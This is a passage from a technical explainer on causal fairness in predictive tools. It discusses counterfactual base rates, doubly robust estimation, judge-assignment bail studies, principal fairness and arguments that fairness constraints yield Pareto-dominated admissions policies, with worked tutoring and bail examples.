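If the district now tutors exactly the students whom the tool flags, a group ends up with less help than before when its true positive rate is below its old opportunity rate. Rearranging the formula, this happens when:

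s > (0.8 − o) / (0.7 · o)

For the minority group, the threshold is 0.2 / 0.42, or about 48%, which Mishler and colleagues give as roughly half. For the majority group it is 143%, so that group cannot end up worse off. Even perfectly effective tutoring can leave a group worse off only if at least 47% of its students in need previously had a tutor, so the groups at risk are those where past tutoring reached the largest share of students in need.

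Part of the minority group's loss comes from the tool flagging fewer students overall. In a district of 1,000 students with these settings, 294 had a tutor before, and 128 of them needed one. With a treatment strength of 80%, the tool flags only about 210 students, of whom 136 need a tutor, so the help is better targeted and reaches slightly more students in need. But the number of minority students in need who have a tutor falls from 72 to about 56, while the number in the majority rises from 56 to about 81. The district could afford to tutor another 84 students, but the tool would not show which of the unflagged students needed it.

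The assumption about rescued students also makes the result look worse than it might be in practice. A real model uses information such as attendance, and a rescued student with poor attendance may still appear to be at risk. If the tool flagged 30% of rescued students instead of 10%, the minority group would lose out only when tutoring worked for more than two thirds of those who needed it.

Real student records have also produced mixed results, although nobody has compared them with Y0. At the Ontario college, McConvey and colleagues tried six corrections that left the model unchanged. The corrections moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two favoured groups that were already advantaged, because the researchers' code classified groups as disadvantaged based on their size. A college that checked only summary fairness measures could have missed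 this.

### Equal callback rates for older job applicants

Hiring provides stronger evidence from real decisions. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés described comparable applicants of different ages. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants, aged 29 to 31, and 14% of the older ones, aged 49 to 51 or 64 to 66.

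The researchers designed the résumés to be comparable, so age discrimination is the best explanation for the gap. Ordinary hiring records can't establish this because older and younger applicants may differ in ways that matter for the job.

Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks, as a firm automating the decision might. They equalised the two groups' callback rates in the training data by randomly deleting older applicants who had not received a callback. This method is cruder than reweighing but has the same aim.

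They then compared false positive rates. A false positive here is an applicant whom the model would call back despite a negative label. They subtracted the older group's rate from the younger group's. Because a callback is a good outcome, a positive difference means the model favours younger applicants.

Measured against employers' actual decisions, a random forest trained on the equalised data had a difference of −3.1 percentage points. It seemed to favour older applicants slightly. But those decisions were themselves discriminatory, so Sariola and colleagues also measured the same model against corrected labels. To correct them, they:

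1. Trained a separate model to predict each applicant's chance of a callback at either age.
2. Used the difference between the two predictions to estimate how much age had mattered to each decision.
3. Removed callbacks from some younger applicants and gave callbacks to an equal number of older ones, choosing them by these estimates, until the callback rates matched.

Measured against the corrected labels, the difference was +4.2 points, so the model did favour younger applicants. For a neural network it was +9.5 points, the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10. The researchers also roughly doubled the discrimination in the data by removing more of the older applicants who had received callbacks. The random forest's difference was then −3.8 points against the original labels and +13.3 points against the corrected ones.

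Training on corrected labels worked better than equalising the rates. It reduced the random forest's difference from 4.2 points to 1.7, but lowered AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks applicants, by about one percentage point.

These results depend on changing the right labels. Nobody knows which individual applicants lost a callback because of their age, and Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for who deserved one. The published algorithm also seems to contain a mistake. It gives callbacks to the older applicants who would have benefited least from being younger, although the stated aim is to find those whose age counted against them. If the researchers' code does the same, the exact figures are doubtful. The gap in the original callbacks doesn't depend on the relabelling.

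The study supports the wider point that equalising the rates in biased records can make a model look fair without removing the bias. It doesn't test the theorem on base rates, because its counterfactual changes the applicant's age, not a treatment, and no past intervention has altered anyone's outcome.

*A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a study of lending, comes closer to addressing the problem of past treatment. A bank decides the size, length and interest rate of a loan, all of which can affect whether the borrower repays. If a bank gave women worse terms, their repayment record would partly reflect those terms. The paper's method estimates what terms a woman would have received as a man, and whether she would have repaid on those terms. A developer can then train a model on the estimated outcomes.

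This method corrects the treatment instead of forcing repayment rates to match. Like Sariola and colleagues' method, it changes the applicant's group, but uses that change to work out a different treatment. It also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the terms and repayment.

### Whether treatment helps or burdens

Tutoring and the treatment in Coston and colleagues' simulation both help the people who get them, so a group loses out when a correction lowers the scores of its members in need. If the treatment were detention before trial, the same lower scores would mean that fewer of them went to jail.

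The classroom where only boys had tutors shows how the same correction can have opposite effects. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants. In each group, 40 would be rearrested if released, and a model flags exactly those 40. A court detains 20 of the flagged defendants in the first group and none in the second. Those 20 can't be rearrested while they are in jail, so they look like false positives. The first group's observed false positive rate is therefore 25%, while the second's is zero.

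An auditor who equalised these rates would remove the flags from the 20 detained defendants, just as the teacher would have removed them from the 20 rescued boys. The boys would have lost their tutors and failed, whereas the defendants would go free and any new crimes they committed would harm other people.

Researchers who build these tools therefore choose their fairness measure based on what a flag leads to. *Aequitas* (2018), which describes a toolkit for auditing models, recommends comparing missed cases when an intervention is "assistive" and false alarms when it is "punitive". *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) gives allocating benefits as an example where missed cases matter most, and denying bail as an example where false alarms matter most.

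Interventions in justice systems can be punitive or supportive. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) notes that a false positive can mean needless detention, but that justice systems also offer supportive services. In the programme that *Case Study* (2020) describes, a team prepared social service recommendations for people whose high scores suggested they might face another misdemeanour charge. The team used a recommendation only if the person was charged again, so a false positive wasted some of the team's time but did little harm to the person. People who were charged again despite a low score could miss out on this help.

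That programme could help only a small fraction of the people who would return, so nearly all of them were false negatives in every group. *Case Study* therefore compares the share of these people the model found in each group instead of the share it missed. For example, if a programme reaches 4% of those in need in one group and 2% in another, those in the first group are twice as likely to get help, but the false negative rates of 96% and 98% look almost the same.

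Some interventions can both help and burden people. A child welfare investigation may protect a child, but it also intrudes on a family where nothing is wrong. McConvey and colleagues point out that students offered academic support they don't need may feel stigmatised, and that they take up an adviser's time that another student could have used.

The distinction also affects which people to compare when looking for bias. With tutoring, the main concern is students with Y0 = 1 who get no tutor. With detention, it is defendants with Y0 = 0 whom a court detains. In an example from Mishler and colleagues, Black defendants who would not reoffend are more likely to be detained than white defendants who would not.

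This second kind of bias can't be detected from base rates. Detaining someone who would not have been rearrested prevents no rearrest, so it leaves both the observed and the counterfactual rate unchanged. If a court needlessly detained 100 people in one group and none in another, the groups could still have equal observed rates and equal counterfactual rates.

Equalising error rates measured against Y0 addresses needless detention, but it can do so by spreading that detention across groups. Mishler and colleagues applied their correction to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, using records of 5,278 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They estimated that, among defendants who would not reoffend if released, the tool labelled 43% of Black and 24% of white defendants as high risk.

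Their correction changed a random 9% of Black defendants' high-risk labels to low risk and a random 23% of white defendants' low-risk labels to high risk. The estimated false positive rates became 39% and 42%. The gap narrowed mostly because the rate for white defendants rose by 18 points, while the rate for Black defendants fell by only 4. In a tutoring programme, the extra flags would mainly waste tutors' time. If judges detained everyone labelled high risk, the extra flags would send more people to jail who would not have reoffended. Mishler and colleagues offer this mainly as an illustration of their method. They draw no firm conclusions about COMPAS because, without advice from experts in the field, they could not easily judge whether the assumptions behind their estimates of Y0 were plausible for these records.

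The COMPAS correction gave false positives and false negatives equal weight. Mishler and colleagues varied the weights on records from the Allegheny County hotline. The corrected tool flagged almost nobody when a false positive counted more than 1.5 times as much as a false negative, and it flagged everyone when a false negative counted more than twice as much as a false positive. Both versions have equal error rates across groups, but neither would help a hotline worker decide which calls to investigate.

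## Whether rates without treatment can be measured

Any exact figure for a counterfactual base rate relies on an assumption about how treated people would have fared without treatment, so a critic can object that nobody can check counterfactual parity directly. Without such an assumption, a school can still work out the highest and lowest values the rate could take.

### Limits from the records alone

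The records show Y0 for everyone who went untreated. For treated people it could be 0 or 1. The counterfactual rate is lowest if no treated person would have had the bad outcome without treatment, and highest if all of them would have:

P(Y=1, T=0 | A=a) ≤ P(Y0=1 | A=a) ≤ P(Y=1, T=0 | A=a) + P(T=1 | A=a)

In the original tutoring example, 150 of the 1,000 students in group X failed without a tutor, and 250 had a tutor. The group's counterfactual rate is therefore between 15% and 40%. In group Y, 350 students failed without a tutor and 50 had one, so its counterfactual rate is between 35% and 40%.

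| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failed with no tutor | 15% | 35% |
| Had a tutor | 25% | 5% |
| **Possible counterfactual rates** | **15% to 40%** | **35% to 40%** |
| **If tutoring never causes failure** | **20% to 40%** | **36% to 40%** |
| Actual counterfactual rate | 40% | 40% |

The ranges overlap, so the records neither establish counterfactual parity nor rule it out. Group X's rate could be anywhere from 25 points below group Y's to 5 points above it. Each range is as wide as the group's treatment rate, and collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow the range. For the Allegheny County hotline, where the county investigated about half of all calls, the range would be about 50 points wide.

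When few people receive treatment, the limits can rule out parity. If the school had tutored only 5% of each group, and 15% of group X and 35% of group Y had failed without a tutor, the ranges would be 15% to 20% and 35% to 40%.

The ranges narrow if we assume that treatment never causes the bad outcome. Any tutored student who failed would then have failed without the tutor too, so the failure rate without tutoring can't be lower than the observed rate. This raises the lower limits to 20% and 36%. The assumption is reasonable for most tutoring but not for surveillance before trial, which can lead to violations.

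Parity is still possible, but only if group X's rate without tutoring is at least 36%. That would require at least 210 of its 250 tutored students to have failed without help. Fifty failed even with tutoring, so tutoring would need to have kept at least 160 of the other 200 from failing. A teacher who remembers how the school chose those students may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

### Exchangeability and positivity

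To get a single figure instead of a range, researchers usually assume exchangeability, which means that treatment is unrelated to Y0 among people with the same recorded characteristics. Without treatment, treated people would then have fared, on average, like untreated people with the same recorded characteristics.

Suppose the school held a mock exam, and the students who failed it are exactly those who would fail the real exam without a tutor. In group X, 400 students failed the mock exam. Of these, 250 then had a tutor. The other 150 did not, and all of them failed the real exam. Exchangeability lets the school infer that the 250 tutored students would also have failed without a tutor, which gives the correct rate of 40%. The same reasoning gives 40% for group Y.

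Now suppose the school has lost the mock exam results. It can only compare tutored students with untutored students in the same group. In group X, 150 of the 750 untutored students failed, or 20%. In group Y, 350 of 950 failed, or about 37%. If the school assumed that tutored students would have failed at the same rates without tutoring, it would conclude that group Y had much greater need. The school could not detect this mistake from its remaining records, because the mock exam result is a hidden confounder, meaning an unrecorded factor related to both treatment and Y0.

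The comparison also needs positivity, which here means that people with any given set of recorded characteristics had some chance of going untreated. If the school had tutored everyone in group X who failed the mock exam, it would have had no similar untutored students to compare them with.

Coston and colleagues think exchangeability may be reasonable for hotline calls, because the county's records include most of the information that call screeners use. Positivity is harder to satisfy, since screeners almost always investigate some kinds of call. Mishler and colleagues removed the roughly 20% of calls with an estimated chance of investigation above 99% from their analysis of the hotline data. Keeping those calls made little difference to their results.

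Removing calls that screeners are certain to investigate makes sense for a risk assessment instrument, because screeners don't need the instrument for those calls. It is less suitable for comparing base rates, because the resulting rates describe only the remaining calls, and the removed calls may be riskier or more common in one group.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation, which Coston and colleagues used to compare their child welfare models, combines two models. One predicts each person's chance of treatment, π, from their recorded characteristics. The other is trained on untreated people and predicts the risk without treatment, μ. Each record then gets a score:

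score = μ + (1 − T) / (1 − π) × (Y − μ)

The average score in a group estimates the group's base rate without treatment. Mishler and colleagues use these scores mainly to estimate error rates, but their formulas also include the group averages.

Suppose a student has a predicted risk of 0.6 and a 0.5 chance of getting a tutor. If the student had a tutor, T is 1, so the second term is zero and the score is 0.6. The exam result isn't used because it is a value of Y1. If the student had no tutor and failed, the score is 0.6 + (1 / 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 1.4. The prediction was 0.4 too low, and the formula doubles this correction because half of such students have tutors and so provide no correction.

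An untutored student who passed and had the same predictions would score −0.6. Neither 1.4 nor −0.6 could be a probability, but only the average score is interpreted as one.

The method is "doubly robust" because its estimate is right if at least one of its two models is right. Suppose five of ten students with identical records had tutors, and three of the five without tutors failed. Under exchangeability, the failure rate without tutoring is then 60% for all ten.

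| | Each tutored student | Each untutored student who failed | Each untutored student who passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right (μ = 0.6, π = 0.5) | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.6 | **0.6** |
| Risk model wrong (μ = 0.4, π = 0.5) | 0.4 | 1.6 | −0.4 | **0.6** |
| Treatment model wrong (μ = 0.6, π = 0.75) | 0.6 | 2.2 | −1.8 | **0.6** |
| Both models wrong (μ = 0.4, π = 0.75) | 0.4 | 2.8 | −1.2 | **0.8** |

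In practice both models are usually a little wrong. The estimate's error then depends on the product of the two models' errors, which is small if both are small. Mishler and colleagues fit the models on one part of the data and average the scores on another. In their simulations, with up to 20,000 records, this approach converged on the right answer faster than one that used only the risk model.

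Double robustness does not protect against hidden confounding. In the school that lost its mock exam results, the best possible models for group X would predict that every student has a 20% risk and a 25% chance of having a tutor. Both predictions are correct given the remaining records, but the estimated rate without treatment is 20% when the true rate is 40%.

Coston and colleagues point out that their theorems hold even with hidden confounding, because the theorems describe how the two kinds of rate are related and not how to estimate them.

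### Bail decisions in New York City

Hidden confounding is less of a problem when chance affects who gets treatment. Bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and defendants cannot choose their judge. If the treatment is detention, Y0 is whether a defendant would commit misconduct if released, meaning that they would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. Detained defendants can do neither, so Y1 is 0 for everyone. The counterfactual base rate for each race is the misconduct rate if judges released everyone. (The two studies below code release as 1, so their Y(1) is Y0 here.)

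*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimated rates without treatment using the nearly random assignment of judges. Among cases in the same court at the same time, each judge should see defendants of about the same average risk. The data covered 310,588 cases with Black defendants and 284,598 with white defendants between 2008 and 2013. Baron and colleagues used the same approach for foster care in Michigan.

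For each race, Arnold and colleagues fitted a curve relating judges' release rates to misconduct among the defendants they released. They then extended each curve to an imaginary judge who released everyone. They tried a straight line, a quadratic curve and a "local linear" fit, which gives most weight to the most lenient judges.

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2026) repeated these calculations using summary figures for each judge and got very similar results. The table uses their figures, and its last row gives the limits they found without extending any curve.

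| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 30.3% | 23.5% | 6.8 |
| Misconduct among released defendants | 32.9% | 26.9% | 6.0 |
| **Misconduct among all defendants (observed base rate)** | **22.9%** | **20.6%** | **2.3** |
| If everyone were released: straight line | 40.0% | 33.5% | 6.5 |
| If everyone were released: quadratic | 42.8% | 36.2% | 6.6 |
| If everyone were released: local linear | 43.6% | 35.0% | 8.6 |
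| **If everyone were released: no extrapolation** | **32.3% to 43.5%** | **28.1% to 39.2%** | **−6.9 to 15.4** |

If the straight line is right, detention makes the gap in observed rates about two thirds smaller than the gap in counterfactual rates. The net averted rate is 17.1% for Black defendants (40.0 − 22.9) and 12.9% for white defendants (33.5 − 20.6). This 4.2-point difference arises almost entirely because judges detained a larger share of Black defendants. About 56% of detained Black defendants and 55% of detained white defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so each detention prevented about as much misconduct in either group.

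### Limits without extrapolation

No judge released everyone, so these estimates depend on how a curve is extended beyond the data. Kolesár and colleagues avoid this by using the same kind of limits as in the tutoring example. For all judges together, the limits are wide, at 22.9% to 53.2% for Black defendants and 20.6% to 44.1% for white defendants.

Randomly assigning defendants to judges can narrow the range of possible rates without detention. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants, and 34% of all defendants assigned to that judge commit misconduct. The rate without detention is 34% if none of the detained 10% would have committed misconduct, and 44% if all of them would have. A second judge releases 80%, and 36% of all defendants assigned to that judge commit misconduct, so the range is 36% to 56%. Because assignment is random, both judges' defendants have the same average risk,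 and the true rate must lie in both ranges, between 36% and 44%. Kolesár and colleagues combined the ranges for about 160 judges or groups of judges for each race, which narrowed the range to about 11 percentage points.

The second judge helps in this example by releasing some risky defendants the first would have detained. Many studies of judges rule this out by assuming monotonicity, which means that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. Statistical tests often reject that assumption, as does evidence from panels of judges who ruled on the same cases. Kolesár and colleagues don't need monotonicity and show that assuming it would not narrow the limits here.

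They do depend on judges affecting misconduct only through the decision to release or detain. This condition would fail if, for example, some judges also set release conditions that changed how defendants behaved. The limits would apply to a real policy of releasing everyone only if the policy itself did not change behaviour, as it might by making arrest less of a deterrent.

The two ranges overlap between 32.3% and 39.2%, so counterfactual parity remains possible. The evidence against it comes from the fitted curves. All three put the rate for Black defendants higher, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because they extend the same judges' records. (The local linear estimate for Black defendants is also just outside the range found without extrapolation, though well within its margin of error.)

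The evidence of biased treatment assignment is stronger. Arnold and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the gap in release rates came from judges treating Black and white defendants differently when they had the same misconduct risk. The straight-line estimates imply that judges released 84% of white defendants and 78% of Black defendants who would not commit misconduct if released. Among defendants who would, the rates were 61% for white defendants and 57% for Black defendants. The average difference is 5.4 percentage points, weighted by how common each type of defendant is.

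Without extrapolation, Kolesár and colleagues estimate that this difference is between 4.0 and 8.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 9.6. It stays positive because changing the assumed misconduct rates has opposite effects on the two comparisons. If more white defendants would commit misconduct than the straight line suggests, then judges released a smaller share of the white defendants who would commit misconduct and a larger share of those who would not. Earlier, simpler limits from Arnold and colleagues, which did not combine the judges' separate ranges, ran from −1 to 10 points. New York's records can therefore show that judges were biased, even though they can't show whether counterfactual parity holds.

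### Filling in missing outcomes

Developers usually need an outcome for each person to train a model, not just a rate for the whole group. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) compared five ways to handle defendants whose outcomes were uninformative because they had been detained. They used 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania and trained models to predict who would fail to appear in court. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died.

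| Method | Treatment of detained defendants | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Keep the recorded outcome | They would have appeared if released |
| Detention as failure | Record a failure to appear | They would not have appeared if released |
| Observed only | Leave them out | They are a random sample of all defendants |
| Observed with weights | Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | Exchangeability and positivity |
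| Nearest neighbour | Use the outcomes of the most similar released defendants | Defendants with similar records behave similarly |

The first two methods correspond to the lower and upper limits on a counterfactual base rate. The others produce estimates between those limits by assuming that released defendants can stand in for detained ones.

Changing the method sometimes changed the predictions more than changing the machine learning model did. But when Steging and Zbiegień tested the models on defendants with known outcomes, the scores were nearly the same, from 9.8 to 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. A developer could not use those scores to tell which assumption about detained defendants was right.

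Errors in estimating missing outcomes can also distort a comparison between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in each group's rate is the share of its outcomes that were filled in, multiplied by the average error in those estimates. Suppose a model underestimates misconduct among New York's detained defendants by 10 percentage points for both races. The estimated rate would be 3.0 points too low for Black defendants, 30.3% of whom were detained, and 2.4 points too low for white defendants, 23.5% of whom were detained. The model would therefore understate the gap between the two groups by 0.7 points.

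Leaving out the missing cases is no safer, because equal rates among accepted people don't guarantee equal rates in the whole population, as Valdrighi and colleagues prove. A lender could make two groups of borrowers look equally reliable just by choosing which applicants to accept.

### Methods that measure fairness against Y0

Several methods use estimates of Y0 to audit or correct models' error rates or flag rates. They do not equalise counterfactual base rates, but they have the same problem of missing outcomes.

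Mishler and colleagues' correction raised COMPAS's estimated error rate from 36% to 39%. Their estimates relied only on sex, age group, number of prior crimes and whether the charge was a felony. A judge might have considered many other facts about a defendant, and any that also predicted reoffending would be hidden confounders. The data also did not record who was released before trial, so the researchers counted anyone who left jail within three days of arrest as released.

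Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *FADE*, offer a more flexible method that combines several models, which can include an existing tool, into a weighted mix. The method penalises mixes with large gaps between groups in average score, false positives or false negatives. By varying the three penalties, they produced 1,331 mixes from the COMPAS data in a few seconds, so a developer could choose among different balances of accuracy and fairness.

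By their estimates, nearly all of these mixes were more accurate and fairer than COMPAS. COMPAS's average scores for Black and white defendants differed by 0.15 on a scale from 0.1 to 1. The most accurate mix reduced the gap to 0.09, and others removed it with little loss of accuracy.

Mishler and Kennedy also ran the analysis on observed outcomes, because the same doubts about exchangeability and positivity applied, and reached largely the same conclusions. Detention may have made little difference to these results, or the records may have contained too little information to correct for it. A sensitivity analysis would show how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusions, but they left this for future work.

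*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit for auditing medical models across combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender together. One component estimates error rates against Y0, using a method from Wastvedt and colleagues (2023). It compares the gaps between groups with the gaps that appear after shuffling the group labels at random. The toolkit doesn't correct the models it audits.

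Souligne and Subbian demonstrated FairLogue on a model that predicts which glaucoma patients will need surgery within six months of diagnosis. The model identified 78% of the white women who had surgery but only 45% of the white men. But for the counterfactual part of the audit, they used a different component, which shuffles group labels without accounting for any treatment, so the example doesn't show how well FairLogue estimates error rates without treatment.

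## Objections to using either parity as the aim

A school that could measure both base rates exactly would still have to decide whether to equalise either of them. Some researchers think fairness depends on how the school chose whom to treat, which neither rate shows.

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose that decision makers should treat two people alike if the decision would affect both in the same way. Their standard, principal fairness, requires that people who share both potential outcomes have the same chance of treatment in every group (formally, T is independent of A given Y0 and Y1). A student who would pass only with a tutor differs from one who would fail either way, although both would fail without a tutor (Y0 = 1).

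### Even-handed decisions and unequal rates

In one example, a judge decides whether to detain people after an arrest. The outcome is whether a person commits a new crime before the case ends. The two potential outcomes, one if the person is detained and one if released, divide people into four types, or "principal strata". Each group has 500 people.

| Stratum | New crime if released (Y0) | New crime if detained (Y1) | Group A: detained / total | Group B: detained / total | Detention rate |
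|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 / 150 | 80 / 100 | 80% in both |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 70 / 140 | 80 / 160 | 50% in both |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 30 / 60 | 20 / 40 | 50% in both |
| Safe | No | No | 30 / 150 | 40 / 200 | 20% in both |

The judge detains the same share of both groups in every stratum, so the decisions satisfy principal fairness. However, neither parity holds.

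| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit a new crime if released | 290 | 260 |
| Crimes prevented by detention | 70 | 80 |
| Crimes caused by detention | 30 | 20 |
| Commit a new crime | 250 | 200 |
| **Counterfactual base rate** | **58%** | **52%** |
| **Net averted rate** | **8%** | **12%** |
| **Observed base rate** | **50%** | **40%** |

Detention widens the gap between the groups from 6 to 10 percentage points, even though the judge is even-handed. On balance, detention prevents more crime in group B, which has more people in the preventable stratum and fewer in the backlash stratum. Neither gap is evidence that the judge favoured one group.

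Equal rates aren't good evidence of even-handed decisions either. Both parities held in the earlier example where a school tutored 200 students in group X and 125 in group Y and prevented 100 failures in each, but principal fairness can't hold there. The school tutored 100 students in each group whom tutoring helped, so such students could have equal chances of being tutored only if both groups had the same number of them. The groups would then also have the same number of students whom tutoring could not help. The school tutored 100 of those in group X but only 25 in group Y, so their chances would differ.

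Principal fairness does not require the decisions to be sensible. This judge satisfies it while detaining 80% of the dangerous people, whose behaviour detention doesn't change, and only half of those whose crimes it would prevent. A judge who decided every case by tossing a coin would also satisfy it.

### When Y0 alone is enough

Coston and colleagues compare people who have the same Y0, whatever their Y1. Applied to decisions, their standard of counterfactual equalized odds requires such people to have the same chance of treatment in every group. By that standard the judge is biased, because among people who would commit a new crime if released, the judge detains 66% in group A (190 of 290) and 62% in group B (160 of 260). The rates differ because the judge detains dangerous people more often, and they make up 52% of this set in group A but 38% in group B.

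The two standards are equivalent if Y1 is the same for everyone, because people with the same Y0 are then all in the same stratum. This was true in the New York bail studies, where Y1 was 0 for every defendant.

Principal fairness also implies the Y0 standard under a weaker condition, that Y1 is independent of A given Y0. If tutoring never causes failure, this condition means that tutoring would help the same share of students in need in each group. The chance of getting a tutor among students in need is an average of the rates for those whom tutoring would help and those it would not. Principal fairness makes these two rates the same across groups, and the condition makes the mix of students the same, so the average is also the same. The Y0 standard doesn't imply principal fairness, because a school could give students in need equal chances overall while choosing mostly those it could help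 in one group and mostly those it could not in the other.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) applied principal fairness to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw a pretrial risk score only when the case number ended in an even digit. The judge then decided whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require a cash bond. Y1 was not constant, because people can pay a bond and leave jail. Of the 481 people in the data whom the judge required to post cash, 110 committed a new offence.

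The score hardly changed the judge's decisions overall. About 75% of people got a signature bond without it and 74% with it. But the share getting one rose from 79% to 84% for women and fell from 74% to 72% for men. Comparing people within strata, the researchers found suggestive evidence that the score had widened an existing difference between men and women, with little effect on racial differences. These were preliminary results from the first year of cases.

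### Replies to principal fairness

Many agencies have to act on risk, whatever the expected benefit. Child welfare screeners, for example, have a duty to respond to danger, so two children in equal danger have the same claim to an investigation, even if it is likely to help only one of them. A comparison based on Y0 fits that duty better than principal fairness does. Principal fairness fits better when a school has few tutors and wants to use them where they will help.

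Principal fairness also takes the effect of treatment as given. In the classroom whose tutor only knew how to help boys, a school could tutor every boy in need and no girls, and still satisfy the standard. None of the girls would pass with this tutor, so none is in the same stratum as the boys who are tutored. The policy would violate the Y0 standard, because all the boys in need get a tutor and none of the girls in need do. The school ought to find a tutor who can teach girls.

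*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) recognises that the benefit of a treatment may itself be discriminatory. Because nobody can observe a person's stratum, its alternative, "benefit fairness", uses the expected benefit for people with the same recorded characteristics. Every group must have the same chance of treatment at each level of expected benefit.

According to *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025), benefit fairness makes the direct impact of decisions equal across groups that have the same distribution of benefits. If treatment also depends only on the recorded characteristics, the groups' net averted rates are equal too, so the gap between their observed rates is the same as the gap without treatment.

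Finally, principal fairness applies to groups and can allow unequal treatment of individuals. Imai and Jiang construct a rule that detains members of one group who score at least 0.4 on some measure, and members of the other who score at least 0.8. Scores tend to be higher in the second group, so the rule detains 36% of each group in every stratum. But it detains a person who scores 0.6 if they belong to the first group and not if they belong to the second.

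### Whether fairness constraints leave everyone worse off

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) object to both standards in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They argue that an institution that adopts such a standard as a rule will usually get results that everyone would consider worse than those it could have had without the rule.

Their example is a college with a limited number of places and 100,000 hypothetical applicants. Applicants from a "target" group have had fewer educational opportunities on average, so they are less prepared and have lower test scores. The college sees only race and test scores. Everyone with a stake in admissions wants more graduates, but they disagree about how much it matters to admit more of the target group. The value of admitting someone is:

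value = chance of graduating if admitted + λ (for members of the target group)

Each stakeholder has their own λ, which can be zero or positive. For each fairness standard, the researchers set λ to 0.25 and calculated the highest-value policy that satisfied the standard. In every case, another policy with the same number of places admitted more target-group students and produced more graduates, so every stakeholder would prefer it, whatever their λ. Economists call the policy that satisfied the standard "strongly Pareto dominated".

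A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a college has 380 places and 320 applicants from each group, half of them strong and half weak. It wants to satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, which here means that both groups have the same admission rate among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same rate among those who would not. The table compares the policy that produces the most graduates under this constraint with an alternative that doesn't have to meet it.

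| | Applicants | Would graduate | Admitted with equal rates | Admitted under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other group, strong | 160 | 80% | 160 | 160 |
| Other group, weak | 160 | 40% | 40 | 30 |
| Target group, strong | 160 | 60% | 150 | 160 |
| Target group, weak | 160 | 20% | 30 | 30 |
| **Target-group students** | | | **180** | **190** |
| **Graduates** | | | **240** | **242** |

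The first policy admits 75% of would-be graduates and about 44% of the other applicants from each group. To do so, it turns away ten strong target-group applicants while admitting weaker ones. The alternative admits those ten in place of ten weak applicants from the other group. Each has a 60% chance of graduating, compared with 40% for the applicants they replace, so the college can expect two more graduates as well as ten more target-group students.

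An efficient policy has one cutoff for each group, because turning away a stronger applicant in favour of a weaker one from the same group reduces the number of graduates without adding diversity. With two groups and a fixed number of places, setting one cutoff determines the other. The college can adjust the cutoffs until would-be graduates have equal chances of admission across groups, but then it has nothing left to adjust, so applicants who would not graduate will have equal chances only by coincidence. Principal fairness requires more coincidences, because it compares people in up to four strata.

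### What the theorem assumes

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies satisfying counterfactual equalized odds or principal fairness are strongly Pareto dominated for "almost every" population. Exceptions exist, but they are as unlikely as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 being exactly 0.5. The theorem lets stakeholders weigh diversity differently but assumes they agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. It also assumes that each group includes some applicants worth admitting and that applicants' values vary smoothly, unlike in the small example, where many applicants are identical.

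The theorem does not cover counterfactual predictive parity. In the admissions example, this standard requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. This is only one condition, so an efficient policy can sometimes meet it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that it leads to a dominated policy in the special case where the target group has a lower average chance of graduating and both groups' chances follow beta distributions with the same "sample size" parameter. With a single cutoff, rejected applicants from the target group would have lower chances on average. To equalise the averages, the college would have to set a higher cutoff for the target group, which would reduce diversity and the number of graduates.

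The admissions example uses each applicant's outcome if the college admitted them, whereas Coston and colleagues use the outcome without treatment. Nilforoshan and colleagues state that their results extend to the outcome without treatment.

The theorem does not measure how much anyone loses. In the small example, the constraint loses two graduates out of 242. The alternative leaves gaps of about 7 percentage points between the groups' admission rates, so a rule that allowed gaps of that size would permit it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, extends the argument to non-causal standards. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate constraints. That is plausible for tight limits, but the size of the loss then matters more than the existence of a better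 policy.

The theorem also leaves out anyone who values equal chances for their own sake. In the formula, the value of admitting an applicant doesn't depend on how the college treats anyone else, so the formula can't express the view that equally qualified people from different groups should have the same chance of a place. Someone who holds that view might be willing to have two fewer graduates, although they would also have to be willing to have fewer students from the target group.

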